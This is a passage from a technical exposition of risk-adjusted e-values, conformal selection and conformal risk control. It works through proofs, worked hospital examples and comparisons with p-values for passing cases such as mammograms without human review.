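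4. Suppose we know the n + 1 cases but not which of them is new. T and the denominator are then fixed, and each case is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected value of the right-hand side is

   Σⱼ [1/(n + 1)] × (n + 1)LⱼAⱼ / (L₁A₁ + … + Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁) = 1,

   or 0 if there are no losses below T.

5. This holds for every possible collection of n + 1 cases. Averaging over the collections gives 𝔼[Lₙ₊₁E] ≤ 1.

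The proof uses only exchangeability and the limits on L. If the model is poor, losses build up quickly among its low-scoring cases. This makes the thresholds low and E mostly 0, so the model clears fewer cases.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves the guarantee for conformal risk control in a similar way, by comparing two rules for choosing a cut-off. The reference rule uses the losses of all n + 1 cases, so nobody can apply it, but its expected loss is easy to bound by symmetry. The usable rule uses only the losses of the n calibration cases and adds 1 for the missing loss, so its cut-off is at least as cautious as the reference rule's. If a more cautious cut-off never increases the loss on any case, the guarantee also holds for the usable rule.

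Some losses don't have this property. For example, if a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, raising the threshold may make it less accurate on the cases it answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Angelopoulos restores the guarantee by bounding how much the usable rule's expected loss can exceed the reference rule's. If that bound is β and the reference rule's expected loss is at most α − β, the usable rule's expected loss is at most α.

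In Bai and Jin's setting, lowering the threshold can only remove cases from the passed group, so the loss from any case never increases, but their proof that E is valid doesn't depend on this. Step 1 compares the two ratios directly, and the usable one is no larger because of the infimum.

### Minima and maxima of e-values

The smallest of several e-values is always an e-value, because it is never larger than any one of them and so its expectation is at most 1. The largest may not be an e-value, because its expectation can exceed 1. Suppose one ticket pays $2 if a fair coin lands heads, another pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Each ticket has an expected payoff of $1. But someone who could choose the winning ticket after the toss would always get $2, so the larger payoff has an expectation of $2. The smaller payoff is always $0, which is a valid e-value but useless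 as evidence.

Statisticians also take a minimum when a hypothesis covers several probability distributions. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) considers a finite list of distributions, each known only up to a constant factor. It uses simulated data to compute an e-value against each one, then takes the smallest. This minimum is at most the e-value for the true distribution, whichever one on the list that is. Bai and Jin take the infimum over possible losses instead of possible distributions. The true loss is random, but the infimum is still at most the ratio at the true loss in every outcome.

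Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, give an example of a maximum that people use in practice. For any fixed κ between 0 and 1, the formula κp^(κ−1) turns a p-value into an e-value. When p = 0.01, κ = 0.5 gives an e-value of 5, and the maximum is 8.0, at κ of about 0.22. Some researchers use this maximum, called the Vovk–Sellke bound, for whatever p-value they observe. Vovk and Wang warn that it is not a valid e-value, because its expectation is infinite when p is uniformly distributed, as it is for an exact test of a true hypothesis. Averaging the formula over all κ does give a valid e-value, about 4.5 when p = 0.01.

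The same problem would arise if a hospital chose γ after looking at the new case. For the new case with a score of 0.20, γ = 0.2 gives an e-value of 5. Lowering γ to 0.11 raises it to 10/1.1, or 9.1. For any case, the largest e-value that the hospital could get by trying every γ is

(n + 1) / (1 + calibration losses at or below the new score),

provided that this is more than 1. For 0-or-1 losses, this is 1/p, where p is the conformal p-value with n + 1 in the denominator, and the rank tickets showed that 1/p need not be a valid e-value. The hospital would also get 1/p if it chose whichever threshold made the ratio largest for the new case.

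Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, point out that Bai and Jin's e-values depend on a level fixed before seeing the data and must be recomputed if that level changes. To let users decide after seeing the data how many cases to select, Zhu and Simeone use e-values based on a ratio of scores, which involves no level.

A hospital that can't settle on one γ could compute the e-value for several choices of γ fixed in advance and average the results. The average is valid because its product with L has expectation at most 1. Vovk and Wang show that, when nothing is known about how the e-values depend on each other, averaging is essentially the best way to combine them among rules that treat them all alike. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* notes that the geometric mean is also valid but never larger than the ordinary average.

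Averaging can still fail a case that would pass with a single γ. If the hospital averages the e-values for γ = 0.11 and γ = 0.2, the case with a score of 0.20 gets about 7.0 and passes. A case with a score of 0.35 gets 5 with γ = 0.2, which would pass alone, but 0 with γ = 0.11, so its average is 2.5 and it fails. Lee and Ren report the same drawback in their setting, where merging e-values with different thresholds often made the method much less able to select good cases.

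Taking the infimum over every threshold as well as every loss would still be valid, but the result would almost always be 0, because the new case's ratio is 0 at any threshold below its own score. Even if only the n + 1 observed scores counted as thresholds, the infimum would be positive only when the new case had the lowest score, which has probability 1/(n + 1) without ties. In the example with nine calibration cases, even a new case with the lowest score would get at most 10/4.6, or about 2.2, because the infimum would also include the threshold of 0.85. Bai and Jin's infimum avoids this because it is taken only over the thresholds that the possible losses produce. For the case with a score of 0.20, these are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55, all above the new score.

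### Losses of 0 or 1

For a plain miss, the hospital needs to consider only ℓ = 1. If the new case is good, its loss is 0 and LE is 0 whatever E is. If the case is bad, its loss is 1, and the ratio at ℓ = 1 is the one in the proof. The e-value becomes

E = (n + 1)1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t(1)} / (1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at most t(1)),

or 0 if t(1) is minus infinity. The three-case example doesn't contradict this, because one of its losses was 0.5.

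In the San Francisco mammograms, n + 1 is 114,230, so γ = 0.2% gives a total allowance of 228.46 cancers. If the new scan counts as a cancer, the allowance leaves room for 227 from the calibration set. If no two cancers have the same score, t(1) lies just below the 228th-lowest cancer score. Since 223 cancers scored 0.20 or less, a new scan with a score of 0.20 falls below this threshold, and its e-value is 114,230/228, or about 501. Every scan up to the threshold gets the same e-value.

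Searching over all losses between 0 and 1 would give a slightly smaller answer. A loss of 0.46 would leave room for 228 calibration cancers, for a total of exactly 228.46 and a ratio of 500. But the loss here can only be 0 or 1, because a cancer is either caught or missed. Bai and Jin note that the same reasoning applies to other losses that take only certain values. If the loss is the number of wrong findings in a radiology report divided by the largest possible number, the hospital can search only those fractions. This may give larger e-values and take less time to compute.

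### Scores that depend on the label

So far the score has depended only on what the hospital knows before it checks the case. Bai and Jin also describe a version in which the score V(x, y) can depend on the label y. The infimum is then over possible labels instead of possible losses. Each label determines a loss and a score for the new case, and therefore a threshold t(y). The same proof works because the true label is one of the possible labels.

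This version can make it harder for a case to pass, because the new case's score has to fall below the threshold for every label in the search. Suppose V is the gap between a patient's forecast and actual length of stay. If the forecast is 2 days, a possible label of 30 days gives a gap of 28 days. Unless the target allows errors that large, the ratio for that label is 0, and so is the e-value. Bai and Jin leave open whether label-dependent scores have practical advantages.

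## Comparing the e-value with 1/α: the bound and the resulting rule

The hospital can now compute a number E for each new case without knowing its label, and it passes the case if E is at least 1/α. The guarantee rests on an inequality that holds for every case:

Lψ ≤ αLE.

If the hospital doesn't pass the case, the left side is 0 and the right side is never negative. If it does, αE is at least 1, so αLE is at least L. Taking expectations gives

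𝔼[Lψ] ≤ α𝔼[LE] ≤ α,

where the last step is the definition of a risk-adjusted e-value. Bai and Jin need nothing else to prove the bound.

This is Markov's inequality with a random loss inside the expectation. If L is always 1, it reduces to the ordinary version, P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α. The loss and the e-value can depend on each other in any way, because the first inequality holds for each case separately.

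### When the bound is tight

Positive e-values below 1/α and any excess above 1/α use up part of the allowed expectation without letting more cases pass. The expected loss therefore equals α only if 𝔼[LE] is exactly 1 and every case with a positive loss has an e-value of 0 or 1/α. The e-values of cases with no loss don't affect 𝔼[LE], but the hospital doesn't know which cases those are.

Blier-Wong and Wang (2024), in *Improved thresholds for e-values*, state the corresponding fact for ordinary e-values. Markov's bound is exact only if E equals 1/α with probability α and 0 otherwise. Few e-values have this distribution, so Blier-Wong and Wang lower the threshold when something is known about E's distribution. For example, if E has a decreasing density, its probability of reaching 1/γ is at most γ/2 for any γ below 1. A test at the 5% level then needs an e-value of 10 instead of 20.

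Bai and Jin keep the threshold at 1/α and design the e-value to suit it. With γ = α, their all-or-nothing e-value is either 0 or at least 1/α. Some of the allowance can still go unused when E exceeds 1/α.

### A rule that needs only a running total

The definition of E involves a search over every possible loss ℓ, but the decision doesn't require that search. F(t; ℓ) is the estimated loss at threshold t if the new loss is ℓ, and t(ℓ) is the highest observed score at which this estimate is at most γ. With γ = α, the condition E ≥ 1/α simplifies in four steps.

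1. E is the smallest of the ratios, so it reaches 1/α only if the ratio for every ℓ does. The ratio is 1/F(t(ℓ); ℓ) if the new score is at most t(ℓ), and 0 otherwise.
2. By the choice of t(ℓ), the estimate F(t(ℓ); ℓ) is at most α, so every positive ratio is at least 1/α. The only remaining condition is that the new score is at most t(ℓ) for every ℓ.
3. F never decreases as the threshold rises, and the new score is itself one of the observed scores. The new score is therefore at most t(ℓ) exactly when F(s(xₙ₊₁); ℓ) ≤ α.
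4. F(s(xₙ₊₁); ℓ) increases with ℓ. If the condition holds for ℓ = 1, it holds for every smaller loss.

The hospital therefore passes the new case if

1 + Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xₙ₊₁)} ≤ α(n + 1).

A new case passes if the sum of the calibration losses at scores up to its own, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1). The calibration cases need to be sorted by score only once, to find the first score at which the running total of losses exceeds α(n + 1) − 1. Every new case below that score passes. In the earlier example with nine calibration cases and a 20% target, the limit is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The running total is 0.6 at a score of 0.30 and 1.2 at 0.40, so every case scoring below 0.40 passes.

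In the San Francisco mammograms, 49 of the 114,229 scans had cancer and a score of 0.05 or less. Adding 1 to the 49 and dividing by 114,230 gives 0.044%. A hospital with a target of 0.05% could therefore pass at least the 36% of scans with such scores.

### The added 1

The 1 is the largest loss the new case could have. Dividing the rule by n shows that the average calibration loss below the new score can be at most α − (1 − α)/n. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives this same corrected target, which lowered the miss rate in the ten-case example from 18% to 9%.

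Because of the added 1, the rule can pass a case only if n is at least 1/α − 1, the same minimum as for the conformal p-value. With exactly this many calibration cases, any positive loss on a calibration case scoring at or below the new case stops the new case from passing. Each additional 1/α calibration cases allow one more unit of loss.

For graded losses, the added 1 can be much larger than a typical loss. The hospital that forecasts intensive-care stays of up to 30 days uses the squared error divided by 900 as its loss, so the added 1 equals the loss from one forecast that is wrong by 30 days, or from 100 forecasts that are each wrong by 3 days. With 999 calibration patients and a target of 0.01, the limit α(n + 1) is 10, which leaves 9 for the calibration losses, enough for 900 forecasts with errors of 3 days. With only 99 patients, the limit is 1 and nothing is left, so a new patient's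 forecast passes only if every calibration forecast with a score at least as low was exactly right.

If the hospital knows that the loss can't exceed some smaller number B, it can add B instead of 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues define conformal risk control this way. For example, if no forecast can be wrong by more than 15 days, B is 0.25. With 19 calibration patients and a target of 0.1, the calibration losses can then add up to 1.75 instead of 1. But B has to be a limit that no loss can exceed, and a future loss could be larger than any in the calibration set.

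### Choosing γ

The user has to fix γ before seeing the data, and Bai and Jin's recommendation to set it equal to α follows from the same derivation. If γ is below α, the positive e-values are all at least 1/γ, which is more than the hospital needs. The rule becomes

1 + Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xₙ₊₁)} ≤ γ(n + 1),

which is the rule for a stricter target. In the nine-case example with a 20% target, lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves no room for any calibration loss. Only cases scoring below 0.10 pass, and their e-value is 10 although 5 would have been enough.

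If γ is above α, more cases have a positive e-value, but the e-values are usually too small to reach 1/α. With γ = 0.3 in the same example, every new case scoring below 0.70 gets an e-value of 3.3, and none reaches 1/α. With γ = 0.2, the cases scoring below 0.40 get an e-value of 5, and all of them reach it. The expectation of LE can't exceed 1 with either γ, so when more cases have positive e-values, those e-values have to be smaller.

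Step 2 of the derivation fails when γ exceeds α, because t(ℓ) may then be a score at which the estimated loss lies between α and γ. The hospital can pass a case only if it meets the extra condition that this happens for no ℓ. If the calibration set has so little loss that the total over all cases, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1), every case passes, whether γ equals α or exceeds it. Otherwise, Bai and Jin find that the extra condition almost always fails in practice. They also prove that, under standard conditions, the chance of passing a case tends to zero as the calibration set grows.

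A hospital could use e-values below 1/α by passing cases at random. Koning (2024), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, describes the equivalent for tests, which is to reject with probability αE, or with probability 1 if αE exceeds 1. If the hospital passes cases with this probability, the expected loss is still at most α𝔼[LE], so the guarantee holds. With a 20% target, a case with an e-value of 3.3 would be passed about two times out of three. Koning notes that statisticians rarely use such tests because they dislike results that depend on something other than the data. A hospital would probably also object to treating two identical scans differently.

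### An example with 19 calibration cases

Suppose a clinic has 19 calibration cases, ranked from lowest score to highest, and a target of 10%. Only the cases at ranks 9, 14 and 17 are bad. The limit α(n + 1) is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so a new case passes if at most one bad calibration case has a score at or below its own.

We find the e-value by assuming that the new case is bad. It then counts as 1 toward the limit of 2, so the threshold can include the bad case at rank 9 but not the one at rank 14. A new case that falls below rank 14 is therefore within the threshold, and its e-value is 20/(1 + 1) = 10, which equals 1/α. A new case between ranks 14 and 15 is outside the threshold because two bad calibration cases already lie below it, so its e-value is 0.

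| New case falls between | Bad cases below it | E-value | P-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 5 and 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Ranks 10 and 11 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Pass |
| Ranks 14 and 15 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 | Check |

The bound is exact here if at least two of the 20 cases, including the new one, are bad. The clinic misses the new case if it is one of the two lowest-scoring bad cases, and by exchangeability the probability of this is 2/20, or 10%. If the target were 14%, the limit would be 2.8, which would still allow only two bad cases. The e-value would still be 10, more than the 7.1 needed, and the miss rate would stay at 10%.

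Now suppose that the cases at ranks 9, 14 and 17 have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the others have none. The running total is 0.3 from rank 9, 0.7 from rank 14 and 1.3 from rank 17. The total can be at most 2 − 1 = 1, so every new case that falls below rank 17 passes.

| New case falls between | Losses below it | (1 + losses below it)/20 | E-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 5 and 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | Pass |
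| Ranks 10 and 11 | 0.3 | 0.065 | 10 | Pass |
| Ranks 14 and 15 | 0.7 | 0.085 | 10 | Pass |

Computing the e-value again requires a search over ℓ. If ℓ is at most 0.7, all the calibration losses fit within the limit, and the ratio is 20/(1.3 + ℓ), which falls to 10 at ℓ = 0.7. For larger ℓ, the loss at rank 17 no longer fits, and the ratio is 20/(0.7 + ℓ), which is at least 11.8. The smallest ratio is therefore 10 for all three new cases.

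### The same decisions as conformal selection

When the losses are 0 or 1, adding them up is the same as counting bad cases. If we divide the rule by n + 1, it becomes

(1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at most s(xₙ₊₁)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the conformal p-value p from the first section, so E ≥ 1/α exactly when p ≤ α. At a fixed target, the two methods therefore give the same result on whether a single case passes.

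Jin and Candès define the p-value more generally, in a method that Bai and Jin call conformal selection. They look for cases whose outcome exceeds a cut-off c, such as compounds active enough to be worth testing, so a bad case has an outcome of c or less. Each calibration case gets a number V(x, y) that depends on its features x and outcome y. The new case gets V(x, c), as if its outcome were exactly c, and the p-value is based on the number of calibration cases with a lower V.

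The equivalence holds for what Jin and Candès call a clipped V, which equals the score s(x) for a bad case and s(x) plus a constant for a good case. The constant is large enough to put every good case above every bad one, so good cases never count against a new case.

With other choices of V, calibration compounds that were active enough can raise a new compound's p-value. Suppose V is the outcome minus the prediction, and c is 5. A calibration compound has an activity of 6, which is above c, and a predicted activity of 8, so its V is −2. A new compound with a predicted activity of 6.5 gets 5 − 6.5 = −1.5. The calibration compound has the lower V, so it raises the new compound's p-value.

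Apart from ties, this choice never gives a smaller p-value than the clipped version. A bad calibration case with a higher prediction than the new case counts under both. But using the difference between outcome and prediction can also count good cases, as in the example, and bad cases with lower predictions. For one case at a fixed target, the clipped version therefore passes everything the other passes, and sometimes more. Jin and Candès recommend the clipped version because it can use the whole error allowance.

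Their main p-value also breaks ties at random by multiplying the added 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, so it can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With four calibration cases and a 10% target, a new case with no bad case below it would pass half the time with this p-value but never with the e-value rule. The two methods agree when the p-value always includes the full 1.

### Graded losses and conformal risk control

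A p-value limits the probability of an event, but with graded losses the hospital wants to limit the average loss. It could turn the loss into an event by calling a case bad if its loss exceeds a cut-off u. If it passed only cases with p ≤ α, the probability of passing a case with a loss above u would be at most α, but the rule would not limit smaller losses. Suppose u is 0.5, every case has a loss of exactly 0.5, and there are 19 calibration cases. None of them counts as bad, so every new case gets a p-value of 1/20 and passes at a 10% target, even though the expected loss is 50%.

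Setting u to 0 would restore the guarantee, because the loss is never more than 1 and any positive loss would count as a full miss. But a loss of 0.01 would then count as much as a loss of 1. In the graded version of the 19-case example, the new case between ranks 14 and 15 would get a p-value of 0.15 and go for checking.

The e-value rule in effect averages over all the cut-offs. For that new case, the p-value is 0.15 if u is below 0.3, because the losses of 0.3 and 0.4 both count. It is 0.10 if u is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.05 if u is higher. The average over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 is

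0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.085,

which is the number in the table. This works in general, because a calibration case with loss Lᵢ is bad for a fraction Lᵢ of the cut-offs. But the guarantees for the separate p-values don't prove that the averaged rule is valid. Each of them concerns the event that one particular p-value is at most α, and the average can be at most α when some of the p-values are above it. The proof through 𝔼[LE] avoids this problem because it deals with expectations throughout.

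The averaged rule is the same as conformal risk control. That method requires that a more cautious decision never increases the loss on any case. Here, each decision is a cut-off c, and the hospital passes cases scoring below c. Calibration case i has loss Lᵢ if its score is below c and 0 otherwise, so lowering c can only reduce the loss. Conformal risk control picks the highest cut-off at which

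(1 + Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) < c}) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

As c rises, the sum stays within the limit until c passes the first calibration score at which the running total exceeds α(n + 1) − 1, so that score is the highest allowed cut-off. A new case scores below this cut-off exactly when the running total up to its score is at most α(n + 1) − 1, which is the e-value rule. If the added 1 alone exceeds the limit, conformal risk control falls back on the most cautious decision, which here is to pass nothing. If the sum stays within the limit with all the calibration losses included, both methods pass everything.

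In their proof of the equivalence, Bai and Jin also pass a case that scores exactly at the cut-off. This matters only if the new case ties with the calibration case that sets the cut-off. Passing only cases strictly below the cut-off makes the two rules agree even in a tie, and satisfies the continuity condition in the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

### What the e-value adds for one case

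Because of these equivalences, a hospital that already uses conformal selection or conformal risk control won't pass more cases by switching to Bai and Jin's e-values if it decides one case at a time with a fixed α.

There is a more general reason for this. Take any rule ψ that keeps 𝔼[Lψ] at or below α, however someone came up with it, and define E = ψ/α. Then E is 1/α for the cases that the rule passes and 0 for the others, and

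𝔼[LE] = 𝔼[Lψ]/α ≤ 1,

so E is a risk-adjusted e-value. Passing cases with E ≥ 1/α gives back the original rule. Every valid rule is therefore an e-value rule, and using e-values can't by itself make a rule better or worse. Koning makes this point for hypothesis tests, where a test at level α is an e-value that can only be 0 or 1/α. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, extend it to decisions with any number of possible actions and any number of losses to control.

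The hospital also learns little from the size of the e-value in this setting. In the 19-case example, the new case between ranks 5 and 6 and the one between ranks 10 and 11 both had an e-value of 10, but their p-values were 0.05 and 0.10. If a radiologist had time to check one of the passed cases, the p-value or the score would be a better guide for choosing it.

Koning generally advises against turning an e-value into a yes-or-no decision because this discards evidence. When α is 5%, an e-value of 1,000 leads to the same decision as one of 20. He accepts it only when the user wants nothing beyond a decision at one level, and suggests that an e-value limited to 0 and 1/α would then have been better from the start. A hospital deciding whether to pass a single scan is in that position, and Bai and Jin's e-value comes close to this two-valued form when γ = α.

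The e-value simplifies the theory. One short proof covers both 0-or-1 and graded losses, and any new statistic E with 𝔼[LE] ≤ 1 gives a valid rule without further proof. Bai and Jin use the same definition to decide many cases together and to handle new cases from a different population. E-values can also help when users choose α after seeing the data.

The e-value can also show where a rule is more cautious than necessary, which happens when 𝔼[LE] is below 1 for E = ψ/α. Bai and Ramdas calculate the gap between 𝔼[LE] and 1 for conformal risk control and use it to construct a valid method that is never more cautious than the original.

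### The best score for a single case

The guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines how many cases pass and which ones. Bai and Jin measure the benefit of passing a case by a reward that the user defines. If the reward is 1 for every case, the expected reward is the proportion of cases that pass. A hospital could instead set the reward to the time a radiologist saves, which differs between scans.

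Let l(x) be the expected loss of a case with features x, and r(x) its expected reward. With a large calibration set, the hospital is in effect choosing which cases to pass to maximize the overall expected reward while keeping the overall expected loss within α. Bai and Jin show that the best score ranks cases by l(x)/r(x), the expected loss per unit of expected reward. The hospital then passes cases in order, starting with the lowest ratio, until the overall expected loss reaches α.

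Suppose half of a hospital's scans take a minute to read and each have a 0.2% chance of a miss if they pass. The other half take three minutes and each have a 0.3% chance. The target miss rate is 0.15%.

| Scans passed first | Others that still fit | Scans passed | Average time saved per incoming scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (lowest expected loss) | A third of the long scans | 67% | 1 minute |
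| Long (lowest loss per minute saved) | None | 50% | 1.5 minutes |

Passing all the short scans uses 0.1 percentage points of the 0.15% allowance and leaves 0.05 for long ones. Passing all the long scans uses all of it. Each long scan carries more risk than a short one but saves more time per unit of risk. If the hospital only wanted to pass as many scans as possible, it would start with the short ones.

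The proof resembles that of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful test. Let b* be the rule that passes a case if l/r is at most c₀, with c₀ chosen so that the expected loss is exactly α. Let b be any other rule whose expected loss is at most α. Both equal 1 for cases they pass and 0 for the rest. If l/r is below c₀, then l − c₀r is negative and b* is 1, so b* − b can't be negative. If l/r is above c₀, then l − c₀r is positive and b* is 0, so b* − b can't be positive. In both situations

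(l − c₀r)(b* − b) ≤ 0.

Taking expectations and rearranging gives

c₀𝔼[r(b* − b)] ≥ 𝔼[lb*] − 𝔼[lb] ≥ α − α = 0,

so b* earns at least as much reward as b.

When every case has the same reward, any score that ranks cases by expected loss is optimal. If the loss is a missed cancer, the score can be the probability of cancer, which Mirai already estimates. For a classifier that picks the most likely label, it can be 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to that label. For intensive-care forecasts with a squared-error loss, the score should estimate the forecast's squared error, which can differ between patients with the same forecast. The model may predict a two-day stay both for a routine patient and for one whose condition could suddenly get worse, but the second forecast is riskier to rely on. Only the order of the scores matters, so an estimate that is twice the true expected loss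 for every case works just as well.

A varying reward changes the result only if it changes this order. For example, if the hospital counts only the good cases it passes, the ratio is P(bad | x)/P(good | x). This rises with P(bad | x), so the order stays the same. Bai and Jin report that the reward seldom made a substantial difference in real datasets, although it did in some of their simulations.

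The result applies in the limit as the calibration set grows, and it assumes that the hospital knows l(x) and r(x). In practice the hospital has to estimate both from cases outside the calibration set, so a hospital with few labelled cases has to split them between training the score and calibrating the rule. Bai and Jin leave open how to choose the score from the data without losing the guarantee, and they expect this to be much harder for graded losses than for losses of 0 or 1.

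## Where e-values and p-values differ

Bai and Jin's e-value leads to the same decisions as the conformal p-value for a single case with a fixed target and losses of 0 or 1. Most other e-values also take values between 0 and 1/α, and rules based on them can be far more cautious than rules based on a p-value. But e-values let a user choose the target after seeing the data, and averaging them over several models doesn't weaken the guarantee.

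### The cost of Markov's inequality

Most research on this comparison concerns prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. To build one, the user tries each possible label y for the new case and tests whether the case would then fit in with the calibration cases. Let V(x, y) be a positive number that measures how badly label y fits case x, such as the gap between y and the model's forecast. Write V₁, …, Vₙ for the misfits of the calibration cases with their true labels, and V(y) for the misfit of the new case with label y. A high V(y) counts against the label, so the conformal p-value is

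p(y) = (1 + number of calibration cases with Vᵢ ≥ V(y)) / (n + 1),

and the user excludes y if p(y) ≤ α.

The soft-rank e-value doesn't rank the new case. It divides the new misfit by the average of all n + 1:

E(y) = (n + 1)V(y) / (V₁ + … + Vₙ + V(y)).

Gauthier and colleagues use this ratio. Its expectation is 1 for the true label, so by Markov's inequality, a user who excludes every label with E(y) ≥ 1/α excludes the true label with probability at most α.

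Suppose n = 99 and α = 0.1, so that a label is excluded if its e-value is at least 10. Rearranging 100V(y) ≥ 10(V₁ + … + V₉₉ + V(y)) gives V(y) ≥ (V₁ + … + V₉₉)/9. The sum is 99 times the calibration mean, so the label's misfit must be at least 11 times that mean. The p-value rule excludes a label if its misfit exceeds the 90th-lowest of the 99 calibration misfits. If the misfits follow an exponential distribution, that cut-off is near 2.3 times the mean. The p-value rule then excludes the true label with probability 0.1, and the e-value rule with probability 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1 in 34,000.

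Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026), in *Set-Preserving Calibration from Conformal P-Values to E-Values*, prove that the soft-rank set always contains the p-value set. In the example, the ten highest calibration misfits are at least as large as the 90th-lowest, so the total is at least ten times that value, and a ninth of the total exceeds that value. As the calibration set grows, the ratio of the soft-rank cut-off to the p-value cut-off approaches μ/(αq), where μ is the mean misfit and q is the value that a misfit exceeds with probability α. For exponentially distributed misfits and α = 0.1, the limit is 4.3.

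Their experiments show how large the difference can be on real data with a target of 10%. Size is the interval length for house prices and the number of labels for the other datasets. An average of less than one label means some sets were empty.

| Data | Model | P-value set: coverage | P-value set: size | E-value set: coverage | E-value set: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Linear regression | 90.1% | 2.19 | 100% | 10.72 |
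| Boston house prices | Random forest | 91.4% | 10.6 | 99.7% | 50.8 |
| Breast cancer (2 labels) | Linear | 92.4% | 0.93 | 98.6% | 1.01 |
| Handwritten digits (10 labels) | Random forest | 90.0% | 0.95 | 100% | 10 |
| Photographs (10 labels) | Random forest | 89.3% | 5.1 | 100% | 10 |

For the handwritten digits, the p-value set usually contained one digit, while the e-value set always contained all ten. For the California data, the e-value intervals were 4.88 times as long as the p-value intervals, close to the formula's prediction of 4.89.

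The loss comes from e-values other than 0 and 1/α. Misfits in real data are spread out, so much of the allowed expectation goes to soft-rank e-values such as 0.5, 1 or 3, which exclude nothing. Bai and Jin's all-or-nothing form avoids most of these values.

A user can get the same effect in a prediction set by giving a label y the e-value 1/α if p(y) ≤ α and 0 otherwise. This is the e-value ψ/α again, except that ψ now indicates exclusion instead of passing. It excludes the same labels as the p-value.

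Other formulas for turning p-values into e-values don't have this property. With 99 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which becomes 4.6 under −log p, 9 under 1/√p − 1, and 1.98 under 2(1 − p). A user with a 10% target needs an e-value of at least 10 to exclude a label, so these formulas could never exclude any. A formula f that works for every p-value must be decreasing and have an area of at most 1 under its graph between 0 and 1. The rectangle of width p and height f(p) fits under the graph, so f(p) is at most 1/p. An e-value of 1/α therefore requires a p-value of α or less, and no such formula can exclude more labels than the p-value does. Alami and colleagues show that, apart from differences at jumps, only the all-or-nothing formula always excludes as many labels as the p-value.

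Besides the simpler guarantee, Vovk gives a second reason why p-values replaced e-values in conformal prediction. With p-values, when cases arrive one at a time and the method breaks ties at random, errors on different cases are independent. A method with a 5% error probability will therefore make errors on about 5% of cases over many cases. Vovk shows that if e-values can't exceed some fixed limit, the long-run average of the true labels' e-values is at most 1. This still keeps the long-run share of errors within α, but it is a weaker guarantee about how the errors are spread over time.

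### Choosing the level after seeing the data

All the guarantees so far require the user to fix α in advance. A hospital might prefer to look at the evidence first. If a scan has a p-value of 0.03, for example, the hospital might decide that a 3% target is acceptable and pass the scan.

Let α̃ be a level that can depend on the data in any way, including on E. The inequality behind Markov's still holds in every outcome:

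1{E ≥ 1/α̃} ≤ α̃E.

Dividing by α̃ and taking expectations gives

𝔼[1{E ≥ 1/α̃} / α̃] ≤ 𝔼[E] ≤ 1.

The left side is the expected ratio of error to chosen level, where the error is 1 if the rule rejects a true hypothesis and 0 otherwise. For a risk-adjusted e-value, the same steps give 𝔼[Lψ/α̃] ≤ 𝔼[LE] ≤ 1. If α̃ is a constant α, this gives the earlier guarantee 𝔼[Lψ] ≤ α.

The bound fails for p-values. Suppose every case is bad and the hospital has 99 calibration cases, so that p is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. If the hospital sets the level equal to p, it passes every case, and the ratio of error to level is 1/p. This is the payoff of the rank ticket that paid 1/p, so it averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 = 5.19.

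With 999 calibration cases the average ratio is 7.49, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. The hospital would announce targets averaging about 50% and miss 100% of cases. With an e-value, the strictest level at which a case passes is 1/E. Choosing that level every time gives a ratio of E, whose expectation is at most 1.

The bound limits a weighted count of misses, in which misses at stricter levels count more. A miss at a 1% level counts as 100, and a miss at a 20% level counts as 5. The expected count per case is at most 1. A hospital can therefore use strict levels for some scans and loose ones for others.

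Cases passed at a 5% level can have a miss rate above 5% even when the bound holds. Suppose again that every case is bad, and that E is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The hospital chooses a level of 50% when E is 2 and 1% when E is 0, so it passes the case only when E is 2. The ratio is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1 and the guarantee holds, but every case for which the hospital chose 50% is a miss.

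This example satisfies the guarantee, but its overall miss rate is 50% and its average level is 25.5%. So the guarantee doesn't keep the miss rate below the average level either. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* warns against reading the guarantee as a promise for each level separately. It also describes the guarantee as stronger than requiring the error rate to be at most the average level, which this example contradicts.

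A hospital that uses Bai and Jin's e-value gains little from this flexibility. In the earlier example with 19 calibration cases and γ = 0.1, every e-value was 10 or 0. At a level of 20%, a case needs an e-value of 5, so the same cases pass as at 10%, but with a weaker guarantee. At 5%, a case needs an e-value of 20, so nothing passes. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* makes the same point about ordinary prediction sets, for which the only sensible level is the one the user started with.

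Averaging e-values built for different γ gives the hospital more levels to choose from, but weaker evidence at each one. In the example with nine graded losses, averaging over γ = 0.11 and γ = 0.2 gave e-values of about 7.0 and 2.5 to the cases with scores of 0.20 and 0.35. The first case could pass at any level from about 14% upwards, and the second from 40%. With γ = 0.2 alone, both would have passed at 20%.

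### Methods that use data-dependent levels

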